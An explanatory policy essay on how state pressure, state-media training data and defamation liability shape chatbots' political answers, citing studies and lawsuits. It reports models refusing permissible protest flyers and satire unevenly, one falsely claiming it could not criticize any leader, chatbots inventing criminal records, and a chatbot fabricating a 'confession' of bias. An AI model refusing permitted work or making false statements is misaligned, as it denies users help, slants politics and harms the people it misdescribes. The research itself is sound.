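The test on Google's servers was part of a larger study by the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content moderation decisions and is funded through a trust Meta set up. The study found that American models also tend to protect leaders who restrict speech. The Associated Press' *AI chatbots are at risk of spreading government restrictions on online speech* (2026) brought the study wide attention in July.

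The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) covers ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Researchers compared five places that actively punish criticism of the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) with five that don't (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). For each place, they chose four targets, such as a named leader, an office, a ruling party and the government as a whole.

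The researchers used seven prompts for each target. Two asked for critical material (a protest flyer and a satirical limerick). Three asked for a yes-or-no opinion on whether the target had done a good job, whether the user should support it, and whether there were good reasons to join a protest against it. The last two asked for an argument that violence against the target was justified and for a limerick depicting or endorsing such violence. They sent each prompt five times, in English and from Australia, and collected 13,524 responses. Automated classifiers identified the refusals and agreed with human reviewers on 97 percent of a test sample.

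On average, the models refused to write the flyers and limericks 14 percent of the time for the permissive places and 34 percent for the restrictive ones. The gap varied greatly by model.

| Model | Refused for permissive places | Refused for restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
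| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

A chatbot that refuses requests unevenly creates a slant. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, wrote all five flyers requested against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles, but none against Xi Jinping, the king of Thailand or the Saudi crown prince. Some of its refusals included the false claim that it could not criticize any political leader.

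The rates of other refusals did not differ significantly between the restrictive places and the rest. Models declined to give an opinion 41 percent of the time for both groups, and declined the requests involving violence more than 90 percent of the time. When they did give opinions, they were less likely to tell users to support the restrictive governments. The models therefore did not generally favor these governments, except for DeepSeek's models on China.

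The models were more likely to answer that there were no good reasons to join a protest when the government was restrictive. The word "risk" appeared in the reasoning for 57 percent of those answers, compared with 12 percent for permissive governments. A flyer against the Saudi government could get someone in Riyadh arrested, and the prompt didn't say where the user was. But this risk explains refusals to write a flyer better than refusals to write a limerick. Refusing also denies help to a protester in Brisbane, who is unlikely to be arrested for the flyer.

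The Oversight Board couldn't determine what caused the differences. It suggests that they may come from biases in the training data, from preference training, or from company policies meant to reduce legal risk or government pressure. It thinks training data probably explains the weaker differences and later training the more consistent ones.

Several results suggest that the models were not following a simple rule to obey foreign censors. Google's two models behaved completely differently, so a company-wide ban is unlikely. Taiwan protects free speech, yet Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5 percent of the requests about it, compared with 7.5 percent of those about the other four permissive places. The model may have been reacting to how sensitive the subject seemed rather than to local law. Turkey's action against Grok evidently did not lead Grok 4 Fast to spare Turkish leaders. The model wrote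 every requested flyer and limerick against them, and none of its 60 opinions about them was favorable.

The study tested models through cloud services, without the filters and instructions in consumer apps. The versions of ChatGPT or Claude that most people use may therefore refuse more often or less often than the tested models did.

### What models learn from state media

A government can influence a chatbot without giving its developer any orders, because developers train models on text that governments have already shaped. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang et al., 2026) found text matching China's state-coordinated media in 3.1 million documents in CulturaX, a large public collection of training data. Those documents made up 1.64 percent of the Chinese-language total, but the share was as high as 24 percent among documents that mentioned political leaders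 or institutions.

The researchers then tested whether state-coordinated articles change a model's answers by further training Llama 2, an older Meta model, on them. After only 6,400 documents, nearly 80 percent of the model's answers in Chinese were more favorable to the government than the original model's answers. If the training had no effect, the figure would have been about 50 percent.

Commercial models behave as one would expect from this kind of training. When Waight and colleagues asked them about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese and English, human raters judged the Chinese answer more favorable in 75 percent of comparisons. According to the Associated Press, ChatGPT answered in English that China is not generally considered a democracy, but in Chinese that it depends on the definition.

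The effect also appears outside China. Across 37 countries, models' answers in the local language were more favorable to the government where the press was less free. This result is only a correlation, since languages differ in many other ways, but the experiment with Llama shows how state media could cause it. The researchers found no evidence that governments had set out to influence chatbots, but they expect governments to try.

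The developer's country and the user's language both matter, but their effects are hard to separate. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* found that differences between models from different regions mostly matched the differences between those regions' main languages. Where a developer is based affects which texts it collects, which languages it supports and which laws it follows. Russia's YandexGPT, for example, supports only Russian and English, so Russian texts may influence it more than they influence Claude.

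### Telling an order from an absorbed lean

When a government orders censorship, companies deliberately steer their chatbots' answers. A chatbot can also learn a political bias from state media in its training data without anyone at the company intending it. Pan and Xu used three comparisons to distinguish these two causes of bias.

Chinese text doesn't appear to be the whole explanation. If it were, Chinese and American models should behave similarly when answering in English. Models did refuse more often in Chinese, but the gap between Chinese and American models was much larger than the gap between languages. The two groups differed much less on 30 less sensitive questions, so the Chinese models weren't simply worse or more likely to refuse questions in general. ChatGLM, the only Chinese model in the study released before the 2023 rules took effect, refused far less often than the later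 Chinese models.

This evidence does not prove that the rules caused the refusals. ChatGLM's university origins could also explain its openness, and past censorship has removed many events from the Chinese internet, so a model trained on it would know less about them. But an error message from a server filter is hard to attribute to training data. The clearest cases of a model absorbing a political lean from its training data are those in which an American model that no Chinese regulator supervises praises China's institutions more in Chinese than in English.

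Customers can press a developer outside China to correct a political lean that its model absorbed from training data, because the developer is free to do so. Some developers already try. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes filtering Russian state propaganda out of the training data, and treating Russian text on certain subjects with extra caution because Russian law suppresses the opposing view. Such filtering also requires political judgment, since somebody has to decide what counts as propaganda.

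This work may be most needed in languages in which few paying customers use a chatbot, such as Uyghur, so developers have the least commercial reason to do it there. State media makes up as much as 17.8 percent of the web text available in Uyghur, according to *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026).

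## Legal liability for false statements

Governments also influence chatbots through their courts, where private individuals can claim compensation for false statements. The market protects these people poorly. If a chatbot falsely tells an employer that a job applicant once went to prison for fraud, the employer is the customer and may never learn that the answer was wrong. The applicant loses the job but, not being a customer, cannot penalize the chatbot company by taking business elsewhere.

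A lawsuit can make a developer pay for the harm caused by its chatbot's false statements. Liability also encourages accuracy more directly than an owner or a regulator does, because an American defamation claim fails if the statement was true. The strength of this incentive depends on how often injured people can win, and on whether it is cheaper for the developer to correct an answer or to have the chatbot decline to answer.

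### What an injured person must prove

Defamation is a false statement of fact that damages someone's reputation, though the details vary by state. In *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Judge Meghan Adams (2026) lists five elements under Delaware law. The statement must be defamatory, reach a third party, refer to the person suing, be something the third party would understand as defamatory, and cause injury.

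The second element of defamation, publication, is easy to prove against a newspaper because every reader gets the same page, whereas a chatbot writes a new answer for each user. People who suspect that a chatbot is defaming them usually ask it about themselves, but an answer that only they have seen doesn't count as publication.

The injured person must also show that the defendant was at fault. Private individuals generally have to prove at least negligence, meaning that the company took less care than a reasonable company would have. Public figures have to prove "actual malice" by clear and convincing evidence, meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. They do not have to prove ill will. When the defendant is a company, the people responsible for the publication must themselves have known or been reckless.

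These rules are hard to apply to a hallucination, because nobody at the company wrote it or read it before the user did. A public figure's best chance of winning is often to warn the company and then show that the chatbot kept repeating the claim. Politicians are public figures, so they have the hardest cases to win, even though they are the people voters most need accurate answers about.

### What a warning does for the developer

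The first major American ruling came in *Walters v. OpenAI*. In 2023 a journalist, Frederick Riehl, asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit involving a gun-rights group. ChatGPT falsely wrote that the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling the group's money. Riehl had seen ChatGPT invent things before, and he knew within 90 minutes that it had made up this accusation.

A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 on three separate grounds, according to Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*. The court found that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact, that Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault, and that he had suffered no recoverable damages.

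Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release a product it knew would make things up. The court replied that this reasoning would make a developer liable for every error, however careful it was. OpenAI's expert testified that its efforts to reduce hallucination were "industry-leading", and Walters offered no evidence against this. The law professor Eric Goldman points out in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* that a company as large as OpenAI more or less sets the industry standard, so it will probably always meet that standard, while smaller developers may not.

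OpenAI's repeated warnings that ChatGPT can be wrong helped it on the first two grounds. AEI, a Washington think tank, welcomes this because it gives developers a reason to be open about their products' faults. Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* (2025) reports that Walters's lawyers compared OpenAI to a gossip who says "I don't know if this is true or not" before passing on a rumor.

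A warning that a chatbot may make errors costs almost nothing to display, and a careless developer can use the same one as a careful developer. If such a warning were always a complete defense, defamation law would give neither developer a reason to improve its chatbot. Goldman notes that defamation suits over chatbot output would then be pointless.

Warnings may also become a less convincing defense as people rely more on chatbots. Tedone doubts that courts can keep assuming that users treat the answers as unreliable. The BBC found that many people already trust AI summaries completely. Developers also advertise their chatbots as reliable.

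Two later courts refused to dismiss cases on the basis of a disclaimer. Google told a federal judge in Illinois that ordinary users would not take its AI Overviews as fact, given the disclaimers, according to *Google: Disclaimers Mean Users Wouldn’t Believe AI Overviews Convey Facts* (Mealey's, 2026). The judge found that the parties disputed whether a disclaimer had appeared. In Delaware, Adams wouldn't consider Google's disclaimers before seeing evidence of what they said and who saw them. Adams also noted that Delaware law, unlike the test Google drew from *Walters*, doesn't require anyone to have believed the statement. A company may still win such a case because of its disclaimer, but only after paying for months of evidence-gathering.

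### Why platform immunity may not apply

Social networks rarely face these suits because Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. If a user of X posts a lie about a neighbor, the neighbor can sue the user but generally not X.

Section 230 does not protect a service for information that it helps to create. The statute defines a provider of information as anyone responsible, even "in part", for creating or developing it. A chatbot composes new sentences, so its developer seems to be at least partly responsible for them. According to the Hoover Institution's summary of a conversation between the legal scholars Eugene Volokh and Jane Bambauer, both hold that Section 230 offers no protection for AI-generated content.

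A developer could argue that its model only rearranges what other people have written. This is more plausible when the chatbot accurately quotes a real page than when the page it cites doesn't contain the claim. In one case against Google, an AI Overview cited Wikipedia for the claim that a man had been sentenced to life in prison, but according to the complaint, the article didn't mention a life sentence.

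Google argued only that Starbuck had failed to allege damages, publication and actual malice. It didn't ask Adams to rule on immunity, and it accepted for the purposes of its motion that an AI's output can be defamatory. If courts eventually grant immunity for text that chatbots quote but not for text they compose, developers will have a reason to show users more of the original text and summarize less.

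### Lost customers and ignored complaints

Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, has two advantages that Walters lacked. It doesn't appear to be a public figure, and it can point to customers who left. The Star's *Who pays when AI is wrong?* (2025) reports that these customers said they had read in Google search results that the company had settled with the state attorney general over deceptive sales practices. The government had never sued or settled with Wolf River. Its executives found the false claims in the AI summary at the top of the results, tried and failed to correct them with Google's tools, and then sued.

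One customer canceled a $150,000 contract even after Wolf River's chief executive explained that the claims were false. According to the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), these facts make the case much stronger than earlier ones. Wolf River is seeking more than $100 million, according to Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era*. Google tried to move the case to federal court, but in January 2026 a federal judge ruled that it had waited too long and sent the case back to Minnesota's courts.

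Prior complaints matter most in the Illinois case, because the court treats James Keene, an author and former FBI operative, as a limited public figure. His amended complaint of October 14, 2026 alleges that in May 2025 Google's AI Overviews falsely described him as serving a life sentence for three murders. He says he complained twice that month and again after June 27, and that Google apologized privately for an "unknown error". The complaint also alleges further false statements from June to September 2026, including another about a life sentence, according to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026). The allegations have not gone to trial, but if Keene can prove them, Google will find it hard to argue that nobody there knew about the false statements.

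A German court has already held Google responsible after a similar warning. When people searched for a Munich publishing house with the word "scam", which Google's autocomplete suggested, the AI Overview described the company as "known for dubious business practices". Google's system had confused the publisher with other firms, according to *Google Found Responsible for AI-Generated Search Results*. The publisher and a related company formally demanded that Google stop, but Google didn't correct the summaries, ASIS International reports. In June 2026 the Munich Regional Court issued a temporary injunction ordering Google to remove the statements or pay a fine. Google plans to appeal.

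The Munich court made much the same distinction as American scholars do with Section 230. A search engine gets some protection for links because they lead to pages that other people control, but Google's own system had written the summary.

In Canada, the fiddler Ashley MacIsaac sued Google after an AI Overview falsely identified him as a sex offender. According to the lawsuit, the error cost him a concert (OECD's *Canadian Musician Sues Google Over AI-Generated Defamation* (2026)). Search Engine Journal reports that the false summary no longer appears. Google can evidently fix particular answers, at least when a case attracts attention.

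### From a false statement to political bias

Robby Starbuck is a conservative activist known for campaigning against companies' diversity programs. He sued Meta in April 2025 because its chatbot had falsely said he took part in the January 6, 2021 riot at the US Capitol. The two sides settled that August, and Meta agreed to have Starbuck advise it on reducing "ideological and political bias" in its AI.

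Starbuck's claim concerned a checkable fact, whether he had been at the Capitol, but the settlement gave him an advisory role on how Meta's chatbot handles politics in general. A court that ruled for him could have awarded damages, but it would hardly have ordered Meta to take his political advice. For a company of Meta's size, an advisory role may also cost less than a trial, particularly when the administration in Washington shares his complaint about liberal AI.

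His advice could still have made the chatbot more balanced if it leaned left, as most chatbots do on American politics. But Meta gave the role to someone with a legal claim and a strong political position, and announced no equivalent role for a liberal activist. No one has published a measurement of how the chatbot's answers changed as a result.

Starbuck sued Google in October 2025. His complaint lists 22 statements that Google's AI products made about him between August and October of that year, including false accusations of sexual assault and an invented criminal record. Google doesn't claim that any of them are true. *Google asks court to dismiss conservative influencer’s AI defamation lawsuit* (Brittain, 2025) reports that the company told the court Starbuck had deliberately misused its tools to produce the statements and had not named anyone who was misled.

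On July 24, 2026, Adams let the case go ahead. A month earlier, the law firm Benesch had described the first wave of these suits as struggling (*When ChatGPT Lies*, 2026), so the ruling was a real change for claimants. At this stage, a claimant in Delaware only has to show that they could conceivably win, so the ruling does not establish that Google defamed anyone.

Starbuck's strongest evidence is probably his letters to Google of July 31 and August 12, 2025, which predate all 22 statements. He had also complained publicly about Google's earlier chatbot, Bard, in December 2023. Adams hasn't seen the letters and doesn't know which false claims they mentioned.

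Some of his other evidence comes from the chatbot. Starbuck says Google's AI admitted that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users and that it had a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. Google objected that Starbuck calls the AI a habitual liar but asks the court to believe its confession. Adams accepted that the AI's statements might be accurate and left the question for later. The statements are very weak evidence, because a chatbot can invent a statistic about its users as easily as a criminal conviction, and it normally has no record of other people's conversations.

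The actual malice rule gives public figures a reason to allege deliberate steering, because that would be enough for them to win, while an accidental error usually isn't. A politically active claimant therefore does better to present a hallucination as political bias, whether or not anyone intended it. The rule is also useful because claimants whose cases get far enough can demand internal documents, which might reveal what a company intended.

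### Companies' own chatbots and Europe's duty of accuracy

A company can also be liable to a customer who relied on its chatbot. The chatbot on Air Canada's website told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the bereavement discount afterward, which the airline's policy didn't allow. In February 2024, in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a tribunal in British Columbia found that the airline had been negligent and awarded Moffatt about 650 Canadian dollars in damages. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

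The case was about a firm's statement of its own policy, so it doesn't make OpenAI liable whenever ChatGPT is wrong about Air Canada. But it gives businesses that use chatbots a reason to demand accurate models from developers. Businesses supply a large share of OpenAI's revenue, so this kind of liability can strengthen the market pressure on OpenAI to make its models accurate.

Europe's General Data Protection Regulation requires organizations to keep personal data accurate and lets people demand corrections. Regulators can fine a company up to 4 percent of its worldwide revenue for breaking these rules. A person who complains doesn't have to prove that anyone else read the false statement, which is the hardest thing to prove in many defamation cases.

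The Austrian privacy group noyb has filed two complaints against OpenAI under these rules. The first, in April 2024, was on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. OpenAI had told him that it couldn't correct the date and could block it only by blocking everything about him. The second, in March 2025, was on behalf of a Norwegian man after ChatGPT falsely wrote that he had murdered two of his children, mixing this with true details such as his home town. By then ChatGPT could search the web and no longer repeated the story, but noyb argued that the false data might still be inside the model.

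### When silence is cheaper than accuracy

OpenAI's reply about the date of birth shows why legal pressure for accuracy can lead a company to block answers instead of correcting them. A language model does not store a false statement as a sentence that can be edited, as a newspaper's archive does. Further training may fix one answer without fixing the next, whereas a filter on a person's name works immediately.

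Liability can make it unprofitable for a developer to answer questions about private persons. Suppose one in every 100,000 such answers causes a $5,000 loss, and the developer has to pay all of it. The expected cost is $5,000 divided by 100,000, or 5 cents an answer. A developer that earns less than that per answer would lose money by answering, so it has a reason to decline.

If the developer can check each answer for 1 cent and prevent 90 percent of the losses, the total cost falls to 1.5 cents per answer. A free user who sees $2.50 worth of ads a year and asks 500 questions brings in half a cent per answer, while a paying user might bring in 3 cents. The table shows the developer's gain or loss on each answer.

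| Situation | Answer without checking | Check, then answer | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free user, developer pays for all losses | −4.5¢ | −1¢ | 0 |
| Paying user, developer pays for all losses | −2¢ | +1.5¢ | 0 |
| Free user, 1 in 50 injured people gets paid | +0.4¢ | −0.51¢ | 0 |

Under full liability, the developer checks its answers for the paying user and refuses to answer the free one. The free user can lose from this, because an answer might be worth 20 cents to someone choosing a builder, but the developer doesn't receive that value. The last row is probably closer to current American law, in which few injured people recover anything. In that case, the developer answers everyone without checking, and the injured people bear most of the losses.

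At the end of 2024, users found that ChatGPT stopped with an error message whenever it was about to write certain names, which looks like a strategy of avoiding liability by refusing to discuss some people. One name was "David Mayer". OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake, and restored it. The others included Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue for defamation in 2023 after ChatGPT falsely said he had gone to prison for bribery, and Jonathan Turley, an American law professor who had written about ChatGPT falsely accusing him of sexual harassment. OpenAI didn't say that it had blocked either man's name to avoid a lawsuit.

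Blocking a name removes true information along with false. Hood had in fact helped expose the bribery, but a chatbot that can't write his name can't report that. The block also affects everyone else called Brian Hood.

Filters of this kind can also create a political slant. If one candidate for mayor threatens to sue and a rival doesn't, the developer may block questions about the first and keep answering questions about the second. Voters could then get answers about only the rival's record. The candidate who threatened to sue would gain this advantage whether or not the chatbot's statements about that candidate were false.

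### Why liability hardly reaches policy

Liability works best against false statements that name a person or company and can be checked against a record, such as claims about a conviction, a lawsuit or a refund rule. The person or company harmed has a reason to find and report the error, and the developer risks paying if it does nothing. Such facts matter in politics because voters ask whether a candidate has a criminal record.

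Most politically slanted statements injure no particular person. For example, a chatbot that exaggerates the benefits of a tariff defames no one. Unlike Moffatt, a voter who believes the chatbot would struggle to prove negligence, because a badly informed vote causes no financial loss that a court could measure. Courts also don't treat an opinion as a false statement of fact, and an answer that leaves out one side's arguments can consist entirely of true sentences. The FTC's theory that hidden steering deceives customers would cover more of these cases, but it depends on a regulator to bring them.

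Defamation law provides only narrow protection against false claims in the debate over whether deporting more immigrants would reduce crime. An immigrant could sue if a chatbot falsely said that he or she had been convicted of robbery. But no individual immigrant could sue over a false statement that immigrants in the United States go to prison at twice the rate of people born there, because American courts generally reject defamation claims based on statements about very large groups. A developer worried about lawsuits therefore has a reason to check the claim about the individual but not the imprisonment rate, though the rate is far more relevant to whether deportations would reduce crime.
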